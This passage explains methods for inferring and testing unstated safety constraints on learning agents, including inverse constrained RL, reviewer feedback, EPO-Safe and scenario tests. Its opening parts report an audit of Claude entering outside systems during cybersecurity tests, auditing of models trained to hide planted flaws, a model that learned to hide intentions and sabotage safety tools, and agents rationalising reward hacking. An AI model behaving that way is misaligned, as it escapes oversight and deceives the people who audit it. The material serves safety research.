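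Auditors can also search old transcripts, but there are so many that they must first decide what to look for. In July 2026, Anthropic used a language-model agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring about break-ins, but the scan looked for a known kind of violation and would not have flagged a harmful action that left no sign of internet access.

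### Planted and natural flaws

Because researchers know which flaws they planted, they can count the ones auditors missed, which they can't do with natural flaws. Planted flaws also allow fair comparisons between tools, and the results for Petri and the honesty adjustment show that a plausible aid can make an audit worse. The success rates are harder to apply to a model whose flaws nobody planted.

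Planting a flaw in a model leaves traces. Having the target continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their flaws from documents, probably because it led them to reproduce similar material. Similarly, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers revealed its flaw by inventing users who said they worked there. A flaw that arises by accident during reinforcement learning has no training documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings, which may make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones.

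Other differences make the planted flaws harder to find. The researchers trained their models to hide what they did, whereas the false tip sat openly in a transcript. Anyone who read that transcript could have objected, but the transcript was hard to pick out from all the others. AuditBench does not test that kind of search, because its investigator talks to a model it already knows is flawed.

The benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model, because all 56 targets have a planted behaviour and the investigator must always produce ten guesses. Llama also has its own quirks, which the researchers did not remove. If the investigator reported one of these, the scoring would count it as a miss even though the finding was real.

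The researchers could also describe all 14 planted behaviours before they began. A successful audit therefore shows that the investigator can find behaviours people already know to look for. It is weaker evidence that the investigator would find behaviour like the false tip, which people had failed to anticipate even when writing a careful list of prohibitions.

A design between the two lets training produce the flaw. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper in which a model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. Auditors who knew nothing about this history could investigate such a model. The researchers would first have to find the model's flaws themselves, and any they missed would be absent from the answer key.

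## From bad episodes to a stated constraint

An objection to one episode can fit several different rules. A ban on submitting forms and a ban on sending invented statements to real people would both have prevented the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but they would permit different actions in many other tasks. Constraint inference means estimating an unstated constraint from evidence about which episodes are acceptable. The evidence can come from people who demonstrate the task properly, from reviewers who judge or interrupt the agent, or from failures.

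### Working backwards from good behaviour

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for the constraint that an expert was implicitly obeying, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it. Most versions assume that the reward *r* is known. As before, J(π, r) is the average return of policy π and *d* is the limit on cost. Write J(π, c) for the policy's average total cost and π_E for the expert's policy. The task is to find a cost function *c* such that

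J(π_E, c) ≤ d, and

J(π, r) ≤ J(π_E, r) + ε for every policy π with J(π, c) ≤ d

The expert must obey the constraint, and no policy that obeys it can exceed the expert's reward by more than a small margin ε. The second condition is needed because a constraint that forbids nothing would satisfy the first.

Inverse constraint learning algorithms usually alternate between two steps, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes. One step trains a policy to maximize reward under the current guess at the constraint. The other revises the guess to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits.

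Suppose an expert in the box world takes the detour and scores 43, although the direct route would have scored 45. The rule "never push the box down" would explain this. So would "never leave the box in a corner", "never reach the goal in fewer than seven moves" and "never leave the expert's route". Each rule permits the detour and makes 43 the best possible score, but the rules forbid different things in other situations. For example, the first rule forbids a downward push in the middle of a large empty room, where it is harmless.

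Assuming a known reward removes another source of ambiguity. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. An expert who merely disliked downward pushes, as if each one subtracted 3 points from the reward, would take the detour just as reliably as one following a rule.

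To choose among the remaining candidates, many methods follow the approach that Scobee and Sastry introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It assumes that the expert is more likely to choose episodes with higher reward. In a world without randomness, the probability of an episode τ under a set of constraints C is

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

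where R(τ) is the total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the episodes that C permits. The best C is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since their rewards are fixed, this is the C with the smallest Z(C) that forbids none of the demonstrations, as *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) explains.

In a third plan for the box world, the agent steps left and down, then pushes the box right twice instead of once. This also takes seven moves and scores 43, but it leaves the box in the corner at the end of its row. If these three plans were the only ones, the expert would choose the detour about 11% of the time with no constraint, 50% of the time under "never push the box down", and always under "never leave the box in a corner". A single demonstration therefore favours the corner rule, which is the right one. However, "never leave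 the expert's route" also gives 100%. On a larger board with many harmless routes, it would fit the demonstration better than the corner rule because it forbids more routes.

The method therefore tends to infer constraints that are too broad. The usual remedy is to look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations well. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's procedure, which starts with no constraints and repeatedly forbids the state-action pair whose removal most increases the probability of the demonstrations.

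A careless demonstrator causes the opposite error. If an expert wedged the box into a corner in one demonstration out of a hundred, the full set of demonstrations would have zero probability under the corner rule, and the method would infer a less restrictive constraint.

Even a well-inferred constraint may be misinterpreted. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover all the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. Suppose a car is travelling towards a cliff at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so a careful driver at that speed is never closer than that to the edge, and the inferred rule will forbid being closer. A car with brakes half as strong needs 50 metres, so it could obey the same rule until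 it was too late to avoid going over the edge.

### Earning more than the expert

A learner that sees only good behaviour has no examples of what to forbid, and collecting them on a real robot could be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) generates them in a model instead. The method uses the demonstrations to learn how actions change the state. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly alters the expert's actions many times and predicts where each variation would lead. For each variation, it adds the predicted reward to an estimate of the reward the agent could get afterwards. If the total is higher than for the expert's own actions, the method treats the variation as a violation.

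If the expert's behaviour was the best that the constraint allowed, anything that earns more must break the constraint, or the expert would have done it. In the box world, the learner could conclude without ever trying the direct route that it breaks some rule. This argument does not establish which step breaks the rule, so the method raises the average estimated cost over the whole stretch. The method also uses optimality conditions from calculus to estimate where the expert was at the limit of what the constraint allowed.

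The researchers tested the method on five simulated robot tasks with hidden constraints, running each ten times. They mainly compared it with ICSDICE, an earlier method given the same 50,000 steps of expert data plus 200,000 steps from policies that might have broken the constraint. The new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8%. In one task with a four-legged robot, ICSDICE averaged 87.5 violating steps per 1,000-step episode and the new method averaged 2.8, though the return was also lower, at 1,130 instead of 1,257. In another task, the new method reduced violating steps from 82.3 to 15.3 and increased the return. These are large improvements, but the robot still entered a forbidden area on about 15 of every 1,000 steps in that second task.

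The argument also depends on the expert being optimal and the reward being complete. If a demonstrator takes a longer route out of habit, the method will infer a rule against the shorter one. The paper treats optimality as an idealisation and supports the method mainly with its experimental results.

Many safety rules concern the order of events, such as waiting until a light turns green, and are hard to express as a cost on individual states. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The method is a game between two programs. The first combines and alters formulas to find a short one that every demonstration satisfies but many episodes from earlier policies violate. The second trains a new policy to collect as much reward as possible while satisfying that formula. If the new policy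 collects reward in a way the expert avoided, the first program has new episodes to rule out.

In one navigation task, the true rule was to always stay more than 0.2 units from red areas, and to stay more than 0.25 units from blue areas until coming within 0.08 of a green one. The program produced a formula for nearly the same rule from 20 demonstrations, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Policies trained on that formula broke the true rule in 1.3% of episodes. A person could read the formula and correct the numbers, which is much harder with a neural network.

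The results were worse in unfamiliar settings. When Cho and colleagues tilted the hole in a peg-insertion task far beyond the angles in the demonstrations, the policy broke the true rule at some point in 63.3% of episodes, though usually only slightly. They attribute this partly to how the policy was trained, which can trade small violations for reward. All the methods they compared also received measurements relevant to the true rule, such as the distance to each coloured area. A program that was not given the distance to lava could not write a rule about lava, however many formulas it tried.

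Demonstrations can still reveal a rule that nobody has put into words. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that some constraints are part of an expert's skill and that experts may be unable to express them. They also warn that, outside the demonstrated situations, a learner may wrongly avoid everything the expert did not do, or may pursue high reward where safety is uncertain.

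### Labels and interruptions

Where nobody can demonstrate the task, people can judge what the agent does. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, have a reviewer watch an episode and label each segment of it safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The reviewer does not say which step, so the learner gives every step the label of its segment. For each combination of state *s* and action *a*, it then estimates

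p(safe) = g / (g + b)

where *g* is how often the combination occurs in safe segments and *b* how often it occurs in unsafe ones. If p is below one half, the learner treats the combination as unsafe.

This can produce a rule that is too broad. Suppose Alice's robot drives through a gate in ten episodes and then into lava in seven of them, and a reviewer labels whole episodes. The gate appears in seven unsafe episodes and three safe ones, so p is 0.3 and the learner forbids the gate as well as the lava. If the gate is the only way to the target, the robot can no longer do its job. More episodes from the same policy would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Labelling shorter segments would help, because the reviewer could mark the drive through the gate safe and the drive into the lava unsafe, but it would require many more judgements.

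The error is at least on the cautious side. Given enough consistent labels, an unsafe step appears only in unsafe segments, so the learner never classifies it as safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the cost limit under the inferred rule also stays within it under the true rule. To reduce the reviewer's work, they show only episodes with enough unfamiliar states. In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, their policies came within about 80% of the best run of an agent given the true costs.

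Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use even less information. A reviewer gives each episode, or part of one, a single label, and the learner knows neither the cost of each step nor the total that the reviewer will tolerate. Many pairs of costs and limits fit such labels equally well. For example, if the true limit is 25, charging every episode an extra 10 and raising the limit to 35 would change no verdict. The learner therefore estimates how much each step reduces the probability that the episode is safe:

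P(episode is safe) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T

A step with p = 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a step with p = 0.5 halves it. Since no factor can exceed 1, the model cannot represent a later action that makes up for an earlier mistake.

Low and Kumar tested this on 12 control tasks in which the true limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode. The average number of unsafe steps was below the limit in every task. For a simulated two-legged walker it was 24.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between training runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. The learner attributed violations mostly to the steps just after the count passed 25. This is enough to train a policy that stays below the limit, but someone looking for the rule might notice the last unsafe step and overlook many of the earlier ones.

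A supervisor can also stop the agent before anything goes wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop as

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)])

The sum is the danger the supervisor expects from the agent's present course, with later dangers discounted by γ, and α sets how cautious the supervisor is. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the supervisor has a 40% chance of stopping an agent three steps from a single hazard of cost 1, and a 55% chance when the hazard is one step away. A stop is therefore evidence of where the agent was heading. A learner that forbade only the place where the stop occurred would forbid too much ground in front of the hazard and might miss the hazard itself.

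Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers videos of an agent and asked whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos with reported stopping times, the model's predicted stopping time was close to the volunteers' median. The teacher in the training experiment was a program that followed the model exactly, so the experiment does not show how well an agent would learn from people who stop it too late or for different reasons.

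### Enlarging the area to avoid

Failures can also change a rule directly. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, presented in December 2025, starts with a written specification such as "reach the goal while staying in the safe area". If the trained policy fails too often, the program collects the last *k* states of the runs that left the safe area. It then draws the smallest convex shape around those states, meaning a shape with no dents or holes, and removes it from the safe area S:

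S′ = S \ hull(last *k* states of the failed runs)

In one test, the shortest way to the goal led through a narrow passage where the agent often failed. AutoSpec used the last ten states to enlarge the area the agent had to avoid, and the agent learned to take a longer, wider route. Its success rate rose from 30% to 75%. Three other procedures change the specification in different ways, such as adding an intermediate goal.

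The convex shape can cover too much. If a robot fell into a pit at each end of a wall with a safe doorway halfway between them, the shape would include the doorway. AutoSpec retrains the policy to check whether a change has helped, so it could reject a change that blocked the only route, but it would have no reason to reject one that blocked a harmless alternative. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. This protects the original rules, but it also means AutoSpec can never relax a rule that was too strict to begin with.

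AutoSpec needs enough varied runs to work with. When it was paired with a learning algorithm that spread its effort thinly, it could not refine some parts of a large task because the agent never completed them. More importantly, the original specification decides which runs count as failures. AutoSpec can find new places where an existing rule is likely to be broken, but it would not flag a wedged box as a problem if the specification did not mention boxes.

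### One bit of danger

EPO-Safe, which Gallego published in April 2026, has a language model write the rule in ordinary English. The model begins with a single instruction, to navigate to the target efficiently. In each of three rounds, it plans three episodes, which a simulator carries out. Each step either triggers a danger warning or doesn't. The model never receives R* or the reason for a warning. It then reads the three plans with their rewards and warnings, forms hypotheses about what was dangerous, and rewrites its instructions as at most ten rules. Each plan comes from a fresh call to the model, so only these rules carry over to the next round.

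Gallego used five of the gridworlds, including the box world and the one with the absent supervisor. In the other three, the agent should respectively leave alone a button that prevents its interruption, go round a track clockwise, and avoid an item that gives 5 points but makes most of the agent's later actions random. One comparison agent went through the same process but was told after every episode that there had been no safety warnings. Another kept its original instruction throughout. The table gives the median final-round R* over three runs of the experiment.

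| World | Claude: EPO-Safe | Claude: reward only | Claude: fixed instruction | Gemini: EPO-Safe | Gemini: reward only | Gemini: fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 43 | 35 | 38 | 43 | 35 | 35 |
| Interruption button | 42 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 | 41 | 41 | 17 |
| Track | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Harmful item | 44 | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

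EPO-Safe did at least as well as the alternatives everywhere, and the median number of warnings in the final round was zero. With the absent supervisor, Claude's three runs ranged from 17 to 41. The paper's text gives 41 for both models, but that was Claude's best run rather than its median. In five text-based office tasks, such as migrating a database, both models reached zero warnings by the final round. Gallego also tried giving a single warning per episode, without the step number, in three gridworlds. Behaviour became equally safe, though sometimes a round later.

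The model needed a good description of how each world worked. With a minimal one, it could not generate alternative routes, and the warnings did not help.

Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes safety worse, because the agent uses reflection to justify reward hacking. In the clearest case, a run on the track, Claude started with the safe clockwise route, and its R* fell from 20 to 0 and then to −10. In the box world, an agent without warnings wrote a rule against moving away from the goal, which excludes the detour. But on the track the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent was failing at its task as well as at safety. In most of the other worlds, reflecting on reward was at least as safe as keeping the original instruction. The false assurance that there had been no warnings may also have contributed, since the prompt asked the model to infer the dangers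 from the warnings.

Gallego also added false warnings to harmless steps. When half of these steps produced one, Claude's R* was 15% lower on average, but the effect varied between worlds. The button and item worlds were unaffected. In the box world, once at least a tenth of harmless steps produced a false warning, the score fell to 35, which is what the agent gets for wedging the box every time. With the absent supervisor, it fell to 17, the score for taking the forbidden short route. On the track, the agent failed at a false-warning rate of 5% but recovered at higher rates, perhaps because it then recognised that the warnings were unreliable. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm.

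### A rule that is too narrow

After its first rounds in the box world, Claude wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe. Gallego presents this as correct reasoning about the hazard. The rule fits the two routes that the designers had in mind, but not the third plan described above. In that plan, the agent moves left, down, right, right, down, down and right. It enters the box's cell only from the west, so it obeys the rule. It reaches the goal in seven moves and scores 43 on R, but it leaves the box in a corner and so scores only 33 on R*.

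The safe agent and this one differ by one push. Claude's agent seems to have scored 43 on R* because its plans happened to push the box once, though the rule didn't require it. A reviewer who saw both plans would have reason to drop the compass directions and write a rule about corners. Reviewers learn most from episodes on which the candidate rules give different verdicts, and one board is enough to distinguish "never push the box down" from "never leave the box in a corner".

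### Does the signal already contain the rule?

An obvious objection to EPO-Safe is that somebody has to decide when the danger signal comes on. If that person knows what is dangerous, they could write the rule themselves, and if they don't, there is no signal to learn from.

Gallego replies that a reviewer only has to flag dangerous actions, while someone writing a specification has to explain why they are dangerous, what takes priority and what the agent should do instead. An automatic monitor could also flag them, for example by detecting irreversible changes.

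The reply is right about people who recognise a problem but cannot put it into words. It is less convincing for the monitor, because someone who programs it to detect irreversible changes has already written a general rule against them. The monitor could still help people discover a more specific rule, such as one about boxes and corners. It would have missed the false tip, which was objectionable because it was untrue.

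Gallego's experiments show that a language model can turn correct verdicts into a usable rule in small worlds. They do not test the reply, because the danger signal came from R* or from conditions that Gallego had programmed, such as stepping on the button. This leaves open whether reviewers who have never heard of the rule would give those verdicts. The work on labels has the same gap. Low and Kumar generated their labels with a script that had access to the true costs. So did Chirra and colleagues, who call for experiments with real people.

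## Scenario tests: making a constraint checkable

A person watching an episode can judge it by a rule in ordinary English, such as "never leave the box in a corner". A test program also needs a specification of which situations to create and which measurements determine whether the policy passes. Engineers who test driverless cars have a standard way of working this out, and it suits other policies too.

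### Three levels of scenario

Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of scenario in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at a single value. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) notes that some later work adds an "abstract" level between functional and logical.

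*SceML* (2021), which presents a graphical tool for writing scenarios, uses the example of a car turning right while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical version gives a range for each parameter. The lane is 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, the car moves at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second, and the bicycle moves at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second. A concrete version picks one value from each range, such as a 3.0-metre lane and speeds of 1.3 and 1.0 metres per second. Varying each parameter in steps of 0.1 gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios, and every further parameter multiplies the total.

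A concrete scenario becomes a test case when someone adds pass/fail criteria, according to the ISO 21448 definition used in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes, such as a starting speed, from those that fix whole trajectories. A policy test needs the first kind, at least for the robot itself, because the policy would have nothing to decide if the scenario fixed the robot's path.

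### A warehouse robot that reverses

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry pallets out of warehouse aisles. The reward function adds points for deliveries and subtracts a few for time and many for collisions. A reviewer watching high-scoring episodes sees the robot back out of an aisle towards a worker, who steps aside. There was no collision, so the robot was not penalized. The engineers agree to add a rule that the robot must not reverse while a person is behind it.

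The functional scenario is that the robot has picked up a pallet at the closed end of an aisle and has to get out while a worker is behind it. For the logical scenario, the engineers choose five parameters:

- the worker's starting distance from the back of the robot, from 0.5 to 8 metres;
- the worker's distance from the centre line of the aisle, from 0 to 1 metre;
- the worker's walking speed towards the robot, from 0 to 1.5 metres per second;
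- the time until the worker leaves the aisle, from 5 to 60 seconds;
- the weight of the pallet, from 50 to 500 kilograms.

These ranges should come from measurements of the building. If the engineers took them from the episode that prompted the rule, every case would resemble that episode.

Next they have to decide what "behind" means. The robot reverses at up to 1 metre per second and can stop in one second, covering half a metre. A worker walking towards it covers up to 1.5 metres in that second. If the engineers define "behind" as a zone extending 2.5 metres from the back of the robot, half a metre will remain between the two when the robot stops. But a robot that is already reversing when somebody enters the zone cannot stop instantly, so the rule has to allow it one second. With time *t* in seconds, the testing criterion becomes:

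TC(τ) = 1 if, at any time *t*, the robot is moving backwards and a person has been in the zone continuously since *t* − 1, and 0 otherwise

A robot that never moved would pass this test every time. The engineers therefore also require the robot to be out of the aisle within two minutes. Since the worker leaves within 60 seconds, a robot that waits can satisfy both requirements. If the worker could stay indefinitely in an aisle too narrow to turn round in, no policy could pass.

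Turning a rule into a formula can easily introduce mistakes. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) require a lunar lander's angle to be at least −0.5 whenever it is below 5 metres. They add (height − 5) to (angle + 0.5) and treat a negative sum as a violation. A lander at 1 metre with an angle of −0.2 obeys the rule, but its sum is −3.7. Rescaling the two quantities to the same range, as they recommend, does not fix the error. Replacing the sum with the larger of the two terms does, because the larger term is negative only when both are. Engineers can catch such mistakes by running the check on a few episodes that they already know obey or break the rule.

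The warehouse engineers then draw 200 concrete cases at random from the ranges for retraining and set aside 300 more that the robot will never train on. Of those 300, 100 come from the same ranges. Another 100 contain something new, such as a worker who crouches, pushes a trolley or comes in through a side door. In the last 100, there is nobody behind the robot, and it has to reverse out within 30 seconds. The original policy fails 62 of the 200 retraining cases. If it had failed none, the scenario would not have reproduced what the reviewer saw.

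### Unit tests for a cooking game

Hand-written scenarios can reveal what an average score does not show, as Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They studied agents for Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, and serve the soup in a dish for 20 points. The agents were meant to play with people, who do not always behave like the agents' training partners.

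The researchers borrowed the idea of a unit test, a small check of one behaviour, from software engineering. They first listed awkward situations, such as a finished soup left on the counter or a partner who has stopped playing. They turned each into one or two concrete cases where anyone could see what the agent should do. Then they watched trained agents and played with them, deliberately acting oddly, to get ideas for more tests. In one test, the agent must move out of the way of a partner who is carrying soup.

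The final suite covered ten types of situation. Each had several variants with the players and objects in slightly different places, because irrelevant details can change what a learned agent does. An agent's score was the share of 50 runs in which it did the right thing. None of the trained agents scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, since an agent built around a hand-designed planner scored 86% on unusual kitchen states and 95% on unusual partners.

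One proposed improvement was to start training episodes from positions recorded in games between people. This raised test scores in almost every category. But average reward, measured with 20 simulated partners, stayed the same for agents trained with partners that imitated human play and fell for agents trained with planner-based partners, so a team that looked only at reward would have rejected the change.

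Training with a mixture of the two types of partner had the opposite effect, raising reward considerably but leaving test scores about the same as with imitation partners alone. The 20 partners used to measure reward were also an equal mixture of the two types, which gave these agents an advantage. The increase in reward came entirely from one of the four kitchens.

Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which several responses would be reasonable, such as when the partner is empty-handed and the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish. This makes verdicts reliable, but the resulting suite will leave out constraints that people disagree about. A test may also fail to measure what its author intended. The planner-based agent had almost no memory, yet it scored 75% on tests meant to require it.

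### Starting close to failure

People had to think of the Overcooked situations themselves. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use a search program to find dangerous starting points in the video game Super Mario Bros., where the unsafe event is losing a life:

1. The program plays the game itself, trying one action after another.
2. When it loses a life, it goes back to the last point where it still had an untried action and continues from there.
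3. When it finishes the level, it marks the states on its successful route where it had to backtrack. These are the boundary states.
4. To run a test, the program replays its own actions up to a boundary state and then hands control to the trained agent. The agent fails if it loses a life within 40 steps.

A boundary state is one from which the agent can still avoid failure, but where some action can lead to a state from which every policy fails. These tests are fair to the agent because the search has already found a way to avoid failure.

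If actions can have random results, the program has to repeat each one to find the possible outcomes. To observe an outcome of probability *p* at least once with confidence *c*, it needs log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*) repetitions. For an outcome that occurs one time in ten, 90% confidence takes 22 repetitions.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents with different sets of available moves. The agent with only two moves failed about 10% of the basic tests, and the one with the most moves failed about 38%. Starting an agent a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed further failures, including some at boundary states where the basic tests had found none. Across agents and stages of training, the correlation between reward and failure rate was −0.7, so agents that earned more reward usually failed less often. But among the agents with little training, the safest earned the least reward.

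To use this method in the warehouse, the engineers would add "reversing with a person behind" to the list of unsafe events and search for a way out of the aisle. They would need to interpret the results somewhat, because the search may put the robot in positions it would never reach by itself.

### Tests that outlast one policy

After retraining, cases that were hard for the old policy may be easy for the new one. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) prove an extreme version of this in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*. If every possible robot behavior were equally likely, no method of choosing cases from a given set would be more efficient on average than any other. Real policies are less arbitrary, since training on the same task tends to give them similar weaknesses.

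How often policies fail the same cases depends on the task. Betten and colleagues used MDPFuzz, the fuzzing program described earlier, to find cases that one policy failed in each of four simplified Atari games. They then tested 20 other policies of similar strength on the solvable cases. These policies failed 87.7% of the time in Space Invaders but only 23.5% in Breakout.

To build suites that are useful for many policies, they ran each candidate case *x* with a selection group of 15 and calculated:

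difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail) / 15 if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise

The highest possible score is 14/15, where the one success proves that the case is solvable. To keep the suite varied, the method uses the grid from quality-diversity search and saves the hardest case in each cell. A case's cell depends on how differently the policies behaved and how confident they were in their actions.

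The resulting suites were harder for the 20 policies that had taken no part in the selection. When the candidates came from a genetic algorithm, failure rates were 6 to 23 percentage points higher than for cases chosen with a single policy. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the rate rose from 77.4% to 91.7%. With candidates from MDPFuzz, the gains were 5 to 17 points. Adding policies to the selection group increased the computation proportionally, but each addition raised the difficulty by less than the one before.

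The grid helped in three of the four games. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest cases led the policies through an average of 2.3 distinct states each, compared with 30.9 for the cases chosen with the grid. Breakout was the exception, where the grid lowered the average from 14.4 to 12.2. All these results use a crude definition of failure: the game ends within ten steps.

The difficulty score has the same drawback as the second-policy check that Kang and colleagues used. If every policy in the group breaks a newly discovered rule in the same case, the method discards that case as unsolvable. The engineers can prevent this by adding one policy that obeys the rule, even a slow one written by hand. In the warehouse, a program that waits for the worker to leave and then reverses out would be enough.

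### Retraining on failures

Failed tests can also be used for training. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta propose a method called counterexample-guided refinement, in which a search program first looks for episodes that break the rule. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how close each starting situation comes to a violation and chooses the next test from that model. A helper policy then trains from the states just before each violation, with an extra penalty for breaking the rule. Small updates then move the original policy towards the helper's actions in those states.

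Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered letting the helper take over whenever a violation was near. They decided against it because the original policy would then never learn a better route around the danger.

They compared the refined policy with three others trained from scratch, all with a penalty for breaking the rule. The table gives the number of failures the search found.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Pendulum | Two-legged walker | Lunar lander |
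|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary episodes | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
| Trained on failures only | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
| Trained on both | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Original policy, refined | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

The 89 for the refined pendulum policy may be a misprint, since the text reports no failures for any refined policy. In the other tasks, refinement did at least as well as training on both kinds of episode and took far fewer steps, though that count excludes the steps used to train the original policy. The walker trained on failures alone did very badly, failing in ways the original never had.

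The search ran again after each repair, so these figures are better evidence than rerunning the original failures would be. However, each search tested the same rule over the same ranges. The method also cannot handle rules about how events unfold over time, so the warehouse engineers would have to reformulate their one-second allowance.

### Rules as small programs

Engineers can also put the rule directly into training. In scenario-based programming, a scenario is a short program that describes one wanted or unwanted behaviour. It waits for certain events and then requests or blocks others, and many scenarios run side by side. For the warehouse, a scenario would block reversing when a person enters the zone and lift the block when the person leaves.

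Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, used this technique on a small wheeled robot that finds its way to a target without a map. They had noticed that even under successful policies, the robot turned left and right on the spot, turned the long way round, and sometimes failed to drive towards an unobstructed target straight ahead. The reward had no specific term for any of these behaviors, so the researchers wrote a scenario to prevent each one. The first, for example, blocks a right turn after a left turn until the robot has moved forward.

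During training, the algorithm counts each blocked action that the policy chooses and adjusts a penalty weight for each rule. To stop the penalties from overwhelming the task, the reward always keeps at least half of the total weight, and the penalties start only once the robot succeeds in more than 60% of recent episodes. The three habits, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode, almost disappeared. The success rate was about 95%, compared with 87% for policies trained without the rules.

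Corsi and colleagues then used a verification program that considers every input to a network and either finds a violation or proves that there is none. Of 60 policies trained with the rules, the program proved that 38 never turned back and forth and found violations in the other 22. None of the 60 trained without the rules complied. For the rule about driving straight ahead, the program proved that 34 policies complied, found violations in nine, and ran out of time on 17. So an average close to zero in simulation can hide a policy that still breaks the rule for some inputs, although some of those inputs may never occur on a real robot.

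### Learning the cases instead of the rule

The main weakness of repairing a policy from failed tests is that the policy may learn to pass those tests without learning the rule behind them. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) saw this twice in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*. They tested Super Mario agents from boundary states and collected recordings of successful play near each failure. They retrained the agents on a mixture of these recordings and the agents' own experience, then tested them again.

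On level 4 of the game, the first repair fixed most of the failures it targeted but caused so many elsewhere that the agents became less safe overall. A second repair, which used both the old failures and the new ones, fixed most of them, though one test still failed in three of the five runs. On level 3, the first repair brought the failure rate close to zero, but the agents kept dying at a point that no test covered.

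The researchers noticed the level 3 problem because the reward stayed low. They added recordings from around that point and repaired the agents again, which raised the reward and kept the failure rate low. The warehouse engineers would have no such sign of a problem, since a robot that reverses towards a worker may receive more reward than one that waits.

They depend on the cases they set aside. Suppose they retrain the robot and get these results:

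| Test cases | Number | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for retraining | 200 | 62 | 2 |
| New draws from the same ranges | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| Crouching, trolley or side door | 100 | 33 | 29 |
| Nobody behind the robot | 100 | 1 | 14 |

The robot still fails nearly as often as before when the worker crouches, pushes a trolley or comes through the side door, even though the first row alone makes the problem look almost solved. The new draws rule out simple memorisation of the 200 situations, but the robot seems to have learned to stop only for an upright person walking along the aisle, which is narrower than the rule requires.

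Before retraining the policy again, the engineers should check whether the robot's sensors detect a crouching worker. If they do not, the policy cannot react to the worker no matter how many crouching workers it trains with, and the engineers would have to improve the sensors instead.

The last row is a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The robot has become reluctant to reverse even when the aisle is empty. Engineers should compare regression results case by case, because a repair that fixed ten cases and broke ten others would leave the total number of failures unchanged. They should also rerun their older tests for collisions and delivery times.

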